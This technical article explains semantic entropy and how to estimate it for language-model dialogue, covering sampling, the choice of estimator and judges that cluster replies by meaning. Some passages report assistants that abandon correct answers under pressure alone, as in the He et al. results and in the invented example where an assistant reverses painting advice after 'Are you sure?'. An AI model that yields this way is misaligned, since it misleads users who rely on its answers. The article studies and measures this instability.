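# Semantic entropy as a measure of instability in language-model dialogue

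## What semantic entropy is and what makes a conversation unstable

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's possible replies to a single input differ in meaning. To estimate it, one gives the model the same input several times, groups the replies by meaning, and calculates how evenly they are spread over the groups. The value is zero if every reply means the same thing, however much the phrasing varies, and it rises as the replies spread over more meanings.

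Researchers at Oxford proposed semantic entropy in 2023 for question answering, where variation in a model's answers to the same question is a fair warning that the answer it gives the user may be wrong. People who build or study chat assistants have a related worry that an assistant may change its advice five minutes later, or give different advice to the next person who asks. Semantic entropy is a natural measure of part of this problem.

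### How one history yields many replies

A conversation with an assistant consists of turns, each a single message from the user or the model. On the model's turn, the software gives it the history, which is all the text so far, including the user's latest message. The model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It scores every token in a fixed vocabulary by how well it would continue the text, then converts the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

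Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability, but many sensible ones remain. A model defines a probability distribution over the possible replies to a given history, and the user sees a single draw from it.

Temperature and the random seed both affect which tokens the decoder draws. Temperature controls how strongly the decoder favours likely tokens. A high temperature gives less likely tokens more of a chance, and at zero the decoder always takes the most likely one, a method called greedy decoding. The seed is the starting value of the random number generator. Reusing it reproduces the same reply if everything else is equal, but changing it may well produce a different one.

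Even at temperature zero, which should eliminate the variation, commercial services still return different outputs, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The cause is that computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order depends on which other requests the hardware is processing in the same batch. When the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a difference in the last digits can change which one is chosen. Hydari and Iqbal add that the system may have fetched different documents or stored memories without the user seeing it, in which case the model received different inputs. Anyone measuring semantic entropy has to keep all of this constant, because the aim is to measure only the variation that comes from the seed.

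### Wording and meaning

Entropy is a single number that roughly measures how hard it is to guess the next draw from a probability distribution. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For text, its value depends on what counts as an outcome.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), the paper that introduced semantic entropy, uses the question "What is the capital of France?" to show how entropy over strings differs from entropy over meanings. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the model gives the right city nine times in ten, but the entropy over strings is still 0.94. Entropy over meanings counts the two Paris answers as one outcome with probability 0.9, so it falls to 0.33. Entropy over strings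 therefore can't distinguish uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about how to phrase it.

Conversation makes the problem worse. A chat reply may run to several paragraphs, may or may not open with a pleasantry, and can make its points in any order. This variation may not matter to the reader, but it inflates token entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word or part of a word, which researchers often average over a reply.

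Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of models from Meta, using two sets of questions. One set, CoQA, contains conversational questions about a passage of text, but they still tested only whether a single answer to a single question could be trusted. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, also studied factual errors in answers. It applied the method to longer answers and newer models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. It also added discrete semantic entropy, a version that needs only the text of the replies and not the model's probabilities.

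### Confabulation and consistent error

"Hallucination" now covers almost every way in which a model's output can be false. Farquhar and colleagues use the narrower term "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Given identical instructions each time, the model sometimes correctly answers G12C and sometimes answers G12D, which is a different mutation. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a plain-language account from the same research group, describes a simple test, which is to ask again with a new seed and see whether the answer changes.

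In the example, a user who receives G12C gets a correct answer, but the model could just as easily have given the other one. The semantic entropy is the same in both cases because it is a property of the question as put to that model, not of any particular reply. A high value means that the content of the answer depended partly on chance.

Suppose instead that the model answers G12D every time. For a doctor this is at least as bad, but the semantic entropy is zero. This is a consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats in nearly every sample. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such errors from confabulations because they have different causes, such as a misconception common in the training data. They also set aside false statements made in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. They do not claim that their method catches any of these.

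In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent only if the model's greedy answer was wrong and fifteen more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all had the same meaning as the greedy one. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell markedly while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, so a larger share of the remaining errors was the kind that semantic entropy is bound to miss. Those models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for today's much stronger systems, but there is no obvious reason for it to reverse.

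One partial remedy is to record a second signal. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) pairs semantic entropy with the probability the model assigned to its own words, because a model could in principle repeat one wrong answer while assigning it a low probability. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that high semantic entropy indicates uncertainty but not its cause, since a gap in the model's knowledge looks the same from the model's outputs as a fault in how the network routes information.

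### Three things "unstable" can mean

Suppose Mara asks a chat assistant whether she has to sand a glossy door before repainting it, and it tells her to sand it. If the model generated ten replies to that same message, six would tell her to sand and four would say that a bonding primer makes sanding unnecessary. Mara sees only one reply and can't know about the others. Within-turn spread is this disagreement in meaning among the replies a model can give to one fixed history. The sotorasib case is an example of within-turn spread in a conversation with only one question.

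In a second version of the story, all ten replies tell Mara to sand the door. She writes back, "Are you sure? My neighbour never bothered," and the assistant apologises and tells her to paint straight over the gloss. Ten samples of this second reply would all give that same advice. Semantic entropy is zero at both turns because there is no within-turn spread. The problem here is between-turn change, a shift in the model's position from one turn to a later one.

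A change of position can be right. If Mara had mentioned that the door was already stripped to bare wood, the assistant should have revised its advice. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) gave the models no new information that could justify a change. After each multiple-choice question, they sent the same short challenge ("Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong") for nine more turns, with the temperature at zero. On mathematical word problems, "Think again" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 40.7% on the first turn to 30.1% at its lowest point. When they repeated the question without a challenge, on 500 of the problems, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so most of the loss came from the pressure.

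These models are old, so the size of the effect may well be out of date. The design still shows that answers can change from turn to turn without any deliberate randomness. It doesn't show how much spread there was within each turn, because greedy decoding returns the top choice no matter how close the second choice was. He and colleagues hypothesize that answers flip back and forth mostly on problems where the model is uncertain. If they are right, within-turn spread and between-turn change will often occur together.

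Run-to-run divergence means that a conversation reaches different outcomes when the whole of it is run again from the start. In the last version of the example, Mara has the conversation twice. On Monday the assistant asks whether the old paint is oil-based. She says yes, and she ends up with sandpaper and a suitable undercoat. On Tuesday she asks the same opening question in a new conversation. This time the assistant assumes the paint is water-based without asking, and four messages later she has a shopping list that doesn't suit her door. Both conversations are orderly, and someone reading only one of them would notice nothing wrong.

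Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this instability on a large scale. They gave 15 models tasks such as writing a function or solving an arithmetic problem, revealed the instructions piece by piece over several turns, and ran each conversation ten times. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same task averaged about 50 points out of 100. Lowering the temperature to zero did little to help. For GPT-4o the gap was still about 30 points, compared with 2.8 when the full instructions came in one message. Laban and colleagues attribute this to cascades, in which one different token in an early turn leads to a different conversation. Some of the variation came from the simulated user, a second language model that did not always phrase things the same way. A gap in scores is also only a proxy for a difference in meaning,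 since two runs can fail in different ways and both score zero.

Drift within a conversation and difference between conversations need separate measurements, because every run could move far from its starting point and still end up in the same place as the others. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a study of long simulated exchanges among models, measures both. It turns each stretch of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. It then compares that embedding with the one for the opening of the same run, and separately with those for the matching stretch of other runs.

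### What the definition covers

Kuhn and colleagues defined semantic entropy relative to one fixed context, and Farquhar and colleagues kept that definition. In a chat, the context is the conversation history. One holds the history fixed, samples replies to it, and calculates the entropy for that turn. The next turn has a longer history and its own entropy. The calculation never compares what the model says now with what it said earlier, or with what it would have said in another run. It measures only the spread of meanings within a turn, so using it as a measure of conversational instability extends the definition and needs to be justified.

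There is a reasonable argument linking semantic entropy to run-to-run divergence. If the user behaves identically in both runs, the conversations can diverge only at a turn where the model's replies differ, and an obvious place for that is a turn where the model could give replies with several different meanings. High semantic entropy in the middle of a conversation would then mark a point where runs are liable to diverge. However, a cascade can begin with a single token, and a harmless difference in wording might change what follows. Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording by design, so it would not detect that kind of divergence point.

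Semantic entropy has an even weaker link to change between turns. Mara's assistant reversed itself even though its semantic entropy was zero both before and after. The question-answering results cannot show whether spread in meaning at one turn predicts a reversal at the next, so testing this requires experiments on conversations. *ERGO* (2025) already tracks rises in entropy between consecutive turns, but it uses token entropy, which is sensitive to phrasing.

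Whether high semantic entropy signals a problem depends on the question. It is a useful warning on trivia questions because they mostly have one right answer. But if a user asks an assistant what to cook tonight, ten samples may name ten different dishes, all of them acceptable, even though the semantic entropy is the highest possible for ten samples.

### A namesake

One line of dialogue research even treats variety as the goal. Han, Kim and Chang (2022), in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, introduced Sem-Ent, short for "Semantic-Entropy", a year before the Oxford paper. They wanted to detect chatbots that answer everything with "I don't know" or something equally dull. Their method converts the responses in a training set into embeddings and groups these into clusters, twenty in their human evaluation. The chatbot then gives one response to each of many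 different conversations in a test set. Sem-Ent is the entropy of the distribution of those responses across the clusters, and a higher score is better. Across eight combinations of model and decoding method, Sem-Ent had a correlation of 0.81 with human judgements of diversity, compared with 0.35 for a common measure that counts distinct word sequences.

Both quantities are entropies over groups of similar replies, but Sem-Ent pools replies to different contexts, while semantic entropy compares replies to the same context. Han and colleagues draw this contrast when they explain why a single-context measure would not serve their purpose. A chatbot that gives one fixed, distinctive reply to each conversation would have zero semantic entropy at every turn and could still reach the top Sem-Ent score. In a paper on dialogue generation, "high semantic entropy" may therefore well be praise for varied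 replies across conversations.

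## Computing semantic entropy for one reply

The calculation has five steps: fixing the conversation history, sampling several replies, clustering them by meaning, adding up the probability in each cluster, and computing the entropy over the clusters. The arithmetic is easy, but the result is an estimate from only ten or so of the replies the model might have written, and it depends more on the choice of formula than one might expect.

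### Freezing the history

Every sample must start from the same history, including the operator's standing instructions and anything else the software adds. Each sample should also be a separate request. If Mara asked her assistant to list ten answers in a single reply, the earlier answers would influence the later ones, so they would not be independent draws. For the same reason, no sample should be added to the history until sampling is finished.

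When Kuhn and colleagues tested their method on the conversational question dataset CoQA, they filled in the earlier turns with reference answers, so the model always continued a correct conversation. An assistant in use builds on its own earlier replies, including the bad ones. To measure a turn of a real conversation, one should therefore keep the history the model actually had fixed.

### From tokens to meanings

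Write x for the history and s for one possible reply, made up of the tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The probability of the whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the history and on the tokens before it:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

A meaning c is a set of replies that say the same thing, which in practice means that each implies the other in context. Its probability is the sum over all the replies in the set:

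p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over every reply s in c

Semantic entropy is the usual entropy formula applied to these sums:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), over every meaning c

With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the nat. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

The "capital of France" example, in the version with two Paris answers, shows the formulas at work:

| Reply | Probability of the reply | Meaning | Probability of the meaning |
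|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | Paris | 0.9 |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | Paris | 0.9 |
| London | 0.1 | London | 0.1 |

The three terms for the wordings are 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230, which add up to 0.94 nats. The two terms for the meanings are 0.095 for Paris and 0.230 for London, which add up to 0.33 nats. London has a tenth of the probability but contributes more than two thirds of the semantic entropy. Unlikely meanings often account for a large share of the total, and a small sample tends to miss them.

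### Three estimators

The table lists every reply the model can give. A real model has far too many to list, so only the M sampled replies are available, along with their probabilities if the interface supplies them.

The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues printed in 2023 takes the log-probability of each cluster and averages over the clusters without weights:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/K) Σ ln p(c | x), where K is the number of clusters

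For the capital example this gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2, or 1.20, but the entropy of two outcomes is at most ln 2, or 0.69. The formula's result can also rise when the true entropy falls. If London's probability fell to 0.001, the model would be almost certain of Paris and the true entropy would be 0.008, but the formula would give 3.45.

Kuhn and colleagues describe this estimator as unbiased. It would be if it averaged over samples instead of clusters, using the true log-probability of each sample's cluster. Nine replies of "Paris" and one of "London" would then give (9 × 0.105 + 2.303)/10, or 0.33 again.

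Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, call the unweighted 2023 estimator "improper" and compare it with one that weights each cluster by its probability. They tested both on four OPT models and three question sets, with ten replies per question. They scored the estimators by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing. The weighted estimator did better in all twelve comparisons. On CoQA and TriviaQA, the gains were at most 0.03. On TruthfulQA, which has about 800 questions, the unweighted estimator did no better than guessing for any of the four models, while the weighted one scored between 0.78 and 0.90. The size of that gap may be partly due to the question set, but there is no reason to use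 the unweighted estimator.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum. They add up the probabilities of the sampled replies in each cluster and then rescale the totals so that they sum to one:

P(c) = (sampled probability in cluster c) / (sampled probability in all clusters)

SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If all three replies in the capital example appear among the samples, this gives exactly 0.33. The sum should include each distinct reply only once, however often it occurs. Otherwise a likely wording counts twice, through its probability and its frequency in the sample. Ten draws of five "Paris", four "It's Paris" and one "London" would then give Paris 98% of the total, and the estimate would drop to 0.11.

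Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) reused the 2024 code for *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* and found two bugs. The code occasionally put identical strings in different clusters, because the model that judged entailment was imperfect. It also left out the probability of the special token that ends a reply, so the probabilities of the sampled replies could sum to more than one. Without that token, the probability computed for "Paris" is that of any reply beginning with "Paris", including "Paris is the capital of France". Grouping identical strings before any entailment test fixes the first bug, and storing the final token's probability fixes the second.

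### Length normalisation

The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. If every token has probability 0.8, a 250-token reply is about 70,000 times as probable as a 300-token one. If one reply in a sample of ten is 50 tokens shorter than the rest, its cluster gets nearly all the weight and the estimated entropy is close to zero, whatever the other nine mean.

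Length normalisation deals with this by replacing the sum of the token log-probabilities with their average. For a reply of L tokens:

p̄(s | x) = exp[(1/L) × Σ ln p(token)]

Both replies in the example now score 0.8, but these scores are no longer probabilities. Two of them in one cluster would add up to 1.6, so Farquhar and colleagues rescale the cluster totals.

Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalisation as assuming that long replies are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. Both Oxford papers concede that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. The assumption seems doubtful in conversation, because a longer reply usually contains more claims, any of which could differ in the next sample.

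Length normalisation does not always help. Kuhn and colleagues found that it made a large difference on CoQA, where some answers are much longer than others, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all are a few words. Ciosek and colleagues ran the 2024 estimator with and without it and could not say which was better. With five samples from Llama 2 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, normalisation raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75. With two samples from a Mistral model on questions people had typed into Google, it lowered the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.65.

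### Counting replies instead

Discrete semantic entropy avoids the issue by estimating a meaning's probability as the share of samples in its cluster. Farquhar and colleagues needed this version for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time, and found that it detected errors about as well as the full estimator.

Take Mara's question about the glossy door again. Suppose that, of ten sampled replies, six tell her to sand it, three recommend a bonding primer instead, and one recommends a liquid that dulls the gloss. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the discrete semantic entropy is

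0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.90 nats

The entropy of ten samples is at most ln 10, or 2.30, which happens when all ten differ in meaning. Dividing by that maximum puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1, and Mara's turn scores 0.39. The divisor depends on M, so rescaled scores from different sample sizes aren't comparable. An even split between two meanings scores 0.30 with ten samples and 0.23 with twenty, though the entropy before rescaling is the same.

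The discrete score is also coarse. With ten samples, only 42 patterns of cluster sizes are possible, and the lowest score above zero is 0.33, which occurs when one reply differs in meaning from the other nine. With five samples, there are only seven patterns, and one differing reply gives a score of 0.50. A small difference between two turns may therefore be due to a single reply.

For chat, counting the sampled replies in each cluster is probably better than adding up their probabilities, even when token probabilities are available. Each reply has the cluster's probability of landing in it, so the share of replies in the cluster is an unbiased estimate of that probability, however long the replies are. Adding up reply probabilities works well only if the sample contains most of the likely wordings. A sample can do this for short answers like "Paris" and "It's Paris", but ten replies of several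 paragraphs each will contain almost none of the wordings the model could have used.

### Temperature

Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Semantic entropy therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model. If each of the three answers about France were a single token, and the table gave their probabilities at a temperature of 1.0, the semantic entropy would be 0.33 at 1.0, 0.11 at 0.5 and 0.43 at 1.5.

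Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy best separated right answers from wrong ones at a temperature of 0.5 on both question sets. Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied, so they cover more of the possible meanings, but it also makes more of the samples wrong. At 1.5, many answers to CoQA questions were nonsensical strings of words from the passage. The researchers checked 100 clustering decisions at that temperature by hand and found only 61% correct, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures.

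Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 a year later and reported that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details. The change of models probably explains part of the difference. OPT was trained only to predict text, while the later study mostly used models tuned to follow instructions, which tends to concentrate probability on fewer replies. A temperature of 1.0 may have given no more variety with those models than 0.5 did with OPT.

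Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-K sampling keeps only the K most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a given total. Farquhar and colleagues used both, with K at 50 and a total of 0.9. In the single-token version of the France example, the two Paris answers together reach 0.9, so nucleus sampling would drop London and the semantic entropy would be zero.

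The best setting depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to flag wrong answers can use whichever temperature works best, and can draw the answer being graded at a different one. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, computed the entropy from samples at 1.0 but graded an answer drawn at 0.1. Someone who wants to know how much an assistant's advice depends on chance should sample with the settings its users get, because those settings determine how much its replies vary.

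### How many samples

Kuhn and colleagues tried up to twenty samples per question on CoQA and found no significant improvement beyond ten. Ten has since become the usual number. But they tested how well the score ranks questions by uncertainty, and a score can be too low on every question and still rank the uncertain ones above the certain ones. An alarm threshold or a comparison between two turns depends on the value itself, which tends to be too low with ten samples.

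A small sample gives too low an estimate on average because chance makes it more lopsided than the distribution it came from, and may leave out some meanings. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two meanings, so its semantic entropy is 0.69. Five samples can't split evenly, so the estimate is always below 0.69. All five agree one time in sixteen, and the estimate is then zero. They split four to one five times in sixteen, for an estimate of 0.50, and three to two the remaining ten times, for 0.67. The average estimate is 0.58.

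The table extends this calculation to larger samples and to a model that gives one meaning 90% of the time, for which the true value is 0.33.

| Samples | Even split (true value 0.69): average estimate | Chance that all agree | 90/10 split (true value 0.33): average estimate | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 6% | 0.22 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.2% | 0.27 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.67 | under 0.001% | 0.30 | 12% |

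Ten samples are enough to detect that a model splits about evenly between two answers, but they are much less reliable for detecting a minority answer. If one user in ten gets different advice, ten samples miss it about a third of the time, and it takes 29 to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. An entropy of zero from ten samples therefore doesn't mean that the model always gives the same advice.

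The shortfall grows with the number of possible meanings. If fifty dinner suggestions were equally likely, the true entropy would be ln 50, or 3.91, but ten samples can give at most ln 10, or 2.30.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same shortfall in language models. A model's true semantic entropy is unknown, so they approximated it from 100 samples with token probabilities. They compared this estimate with discrete semantic entropy from ten samples, for five models and four question sets. The error was small where a model's answers nearly all agreed. On biomedical questions, many of which have several acceptable answers, the typical error (root mean squared error) was between 1.3 and 1.4 nats, more than the score for Mara's turn.

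### Allowing for meanings that did not turn up

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species from a limited number of catches. They usually look at how many species they have caught exactly once. If there are many, others probably remain to be found. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next draw belongs to a new category is about f₁/M, where f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once.

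Mara's ten replies contain one such category, the liquid that dulls the gloss. The estimated coverage, which is the share of the probability that belongs to meanings already seen, is therefore 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The Chao–Shen estimator, which McCabe and colleagues borrow from ecology, multiplies each observed share by the coverage to make room for unseen meanings. Here the shares become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. It then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning that likely would appear at least once in M draws:

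SE(x) ≈ −Σ q ln q / [1 − (1 − q)ᴹ], where q is a share multiplied by the coverage

The divisor for a common meaning is close to one, so its term barely changes. For the meaning with q = 0.09, the divisor is 0.61, so the term grows by more than half to account for other rare meanings that the sample missed. The total for Mara's turn rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

The correction fails at both extremes. If all ten replies differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined. If all ten agree, no category appears only once, so nothing is corrected and the estimate stays at zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine Good–Turing with a graded count of meanings, computed from how strongly the replies in each pair entail each other. This hybrid had a lower average error than plain counting for every model and question set. On the biomedical questions, the typical error fell to between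 0.8 and 0.9 nats, which is clearly better but still large.

Newer work refines the estimate of what is missing. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) chooses the unseen probability m so that, if m were correct, a new sample of the same size would be expected to miss m as well. If Mara's assistant had exactly one more possible answer, SENECA would estimate m at about 0.08, compared with 0.10 from Good–Turing. In simulations with ten draws from 72 distributions, SENECA had the lowest average error whenever there were more categories than draws. A variant came third among the methods compared for detecting wrong answers from language models. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) also combines Good–Turing with a graph of how similar the replies are, and reports gains mainly at the smallest sample sizes.

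None of these methods can remove the bias entirely because, as McCabe and Huang note, no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general. They also note that the estimators with the least bias tend to vary more between samples. This extra noise is a drawback when comparing two turns of a conversation because it doesn't partly cancel out, as a constant bias would.

### The Bayesian estimator

If five sampled replies all have the same meaning, the model may always give that answer, or it may give a different one a tenth of the time. Calculating entropy from the counts gives zero in both cases. Ciosek and colleagues instead average the entropies of all the distributions over meanings that could have produced the sample, weighting each by how plausible it is.

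Suppose first that the number of possible meanings, K, is known. The belief about their probabilities takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. It begins with a small number α for each meaning, as if one had already seen α replies of each kind, and every real reply adds one to the count for its meaning. If c is the number of replies with a given meaning, the average entropy under this belief is

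ψ(M + Kα + 1) − Σ [(c + α)/(M + Kα)] × ψ(c + α + 1)

where the sum runs over all K meanings, including those with no replies, and ψ is the digamma function, a standard function that grows roughly like a logarithm. With two possible meanings and α set to 1, five unanimous replies give 0.35 nats and ten give 0.25. The estimate moves towards zero as agreement accumulates but doesn't reach it.

In practice K is unknown, and the entropy estimate depends on it. With α still at 1, Mara's split of six, three and one gives 0.91 if there are three possible meanings and 1.22 if there are five. Ciosek and colleagues estimate how common each value of K is from 200 training questions, then average over the values consistent with the sample. This works if new questions resemble the training questions, so a chat that moves from a factual question to dinner ideas would be a harder case.

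The estimator also uses token probabilities, but only as lower bounds on the probability of each meaning. If "Paris" has probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, their shared meaning has probability at least 0.9, because other wordings can only add to it. The method discards every distribution that violates such a bound. Even a single sample can therefore be informative, since a reply with probability 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 for other meanings. With one sample per question, the older estimators always give zero, so their AUROC is 0.5. The Bayesian estimator's AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the model and the question set.

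The belief also has a variance, which indicates how uncertain the estimate still is. The software can keep sampling until the variance falls below a chosen limit, so that easy questions get few samples and hard ones get more. The paper prints the inequality for this stopping rule the wrong way round, so implementations need to reverse it. With this adaptive scheme, Ciosek and colleagues needed on average 59% as many samples as the 2024 method to reach the same AUROC.

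They tested three models, from the Llama and Mistral families, on four sets of short-answer questions. The advantage over plain counting was greatest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, the AUROC with two samples was 0.74, compared with 0.67 for plain counting. With five samples it was 0.76, compared with 0.73.

The gain would probably be smaller for dialogue, because any particular 300-token reply has a probability so close to zero that the lower bounds rule out almost nothing. That leaves the version that uses only counts, and its estimate from a small sample depends heavily on the assumed number of meanings.

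### Models that reason first, and restricted interfaces

The models in the studies above all answered directly. Many newer ones first generate a long passage of reasoning, which the user may not see, and then write the reply. If r stands for the reasoning, the probability of a reply is an average over all the reasoning that could have come before it:

p(s | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(s | r, x), over every possible r

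The token probabilities of the visible reply give only the last factor, for the one passage of reasoning that the model produced. They can be close to one even when a second run would reach a different conclusion. Suppose Mara's assistant settles on sanding in 60% of its reasoning passages and on primer in the rest, and its reply always follows its reasoning. The semantic entropy of the reply is then 0.67. Resampling only the final text after one fixed passage of reasoning would give an entropy of zero.

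Each sample should therefore repeat the reasoning from the start, and the clustering should compare only the replies. Counting the replies in each cluster still works, because each run draws a reply with the correct overall probability. Estimators that use token probabilities are harder to justify, because the interface may not provide the probabilities of the hidden reasoning. Even if it did, computing a reply's overall probability would require summing over an enormous number of possible reasoning passages.

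When an interface returns only text, the available estimators are discrete semantic entropy, the Good–Turing and Chao–Shen corrections, and the Bayesian estimator without its lower bounds. When an interface also returns probabilities, it is worth checking whether they were computed before temperature and nucleus sampling were applied. If so, they describe a different distribution from the one that produced the replies.

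If the provider fixes the temperature, researchers can't search for the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones, and a comparison with another model may partly reflect a difference in temperature. These limits matter less for measuring instability, because an assistant built on such an interface answers its users at the same fixed temperature, so the samples show the variation those users face.

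## Deciding which replies mean the same thing

Every estimator of semantic entropy needs replies already sorted by meaning. A second model, the judge, usually sorts them by reading two at a time and deciding whether they mean the same thing. Its mistakes directly affect the score. If the judge splits ten equivalent replies into five clusters of two, the semantic entropy is 1.61 instead of zero.

### The entailment test

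One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The door needs sanding with fine paper" entails "The door needs sanding", but the reverse fails, because the paper might be coarse. Kuhn and colleagues count two replies as equivalent only if each entails the other, a test called bidirectional entailment. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the first sampled reply in a cluster of its own.
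2. Take the next reply and pair it with the first member of an existing cluster.
3. Attach the history to both. Ask the judge whether the older reply entails the newer one, then whether the newer entails the older.
4. If both verdicts are "entailment", add the reply to that cluster and go on to the next reply.
5. If not, try the next cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one.

The pseudocode in the 2023 paper omits the instruction to move on to the next reply after a match, so a literal implementation would give every reply its own cluster, even if it had already joined an existing one. Ten replies require 9 comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison requires two verdicts.

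The comparison has to include the conversation history because the meaning of a reply can depend on it. "Paris" alone isn't a statement, so it can't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" In a conversation, the missing words may be several turns back, and small classifiers can't always process that much text. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for instance, capped each pair of answers at 100 tokens in some of its runs, which would leave no room for a chat history. A long shared history may also mislead a small classifier, since two inputs that differ only in their last ten words look nearly identical. It is probably safer to attach only the earlier messages that the replies depend on.

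Comparing each new reply with just one member of a cluster relies on transitivity: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. That holds for meanings but not always for a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts "Sand it lightly" as equivalent to both "Sand it" and "Scuff it up a bit", but doesn't consider those two equivalent to each other. If "Sand it lightly" comes first, all three replies share a cluster and the entropy is zero. In any other order, one reply ends up alone and the entropy is 0.64. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter, but they saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the clusters.

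*Functional Entropy* (2026) tested the effect of sample order on programming tasks, where a language model judged whether two programs do the same thing. The researchers shuffled the ten samples for each problem ten times. The AUROC barely changed, and scores from different shuffles correlated above 0.82 in every setting and above 0.94 in most. So order matters little for ranking many problems, but it could still change the score of a single turn, as it does in the sanding example.

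If a new reply joins a cluster whenever it matches any member, a chain of near-equivalent replies can put unrelated texts in the same cluster. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) clusters factual claims this way and needs a further step to break up the largest clusters.

### How accurate the judges are

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model that its users had trained further on sentence pairs labelled "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". To check it, they labelled 300 generations by hand. The classifier's accuracy was 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. (The paper's appendix gives 300 for each question set, and 95.3% for CoQA.)

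These are good figures for a single comparison, but scoring a turn takes many. Suppose a judge wrongly separates 5% of equivalent pairs, with each error independent of the others. If ten replies all mean the same thing, the chance that it gets at least one of the nine comparisons wrong is 37%. More than a third of perfectly stable turns would score 0.33 or higher. The real rate may be higher or lower, because the published accuracy doesn't separate false splits from false merges, and a judge's mistakes tend to cluster on the same awkward phrasings.

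False merges have the opposite effect because they hide disagreement. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which also used a small entailment classifier on trivia questions, audited 200 merged pairs and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. The paper kept exact matching of short answers as its main method and used entailment only as a check. Exact matching doesn't work for chat, where two replies are rarely identical.

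Knowing the judge's error rates only partly solves the problem. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) shows that if those rates differ from pair to pair, they can change how quickly even the best possible estimate improves with more samples. The rates will almost certainly differ in dialogue, because it is easier to judge whether two replies give the same date than whether two condolences mean the same thing.

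The alternative to a small classifier is to prompt a general language model. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two in 2024 and chose GPT-3.5 for their question-answering experiments. They gave it the question and two possible answers, then asked whether the first "semantically entails" the second. GPT-3.5's judgments agreed well with those of human raters and worked well for detecting wrong answers. For claims from biographies, however, they went back to DeBERTa, which gave the best AUROC on their training data.

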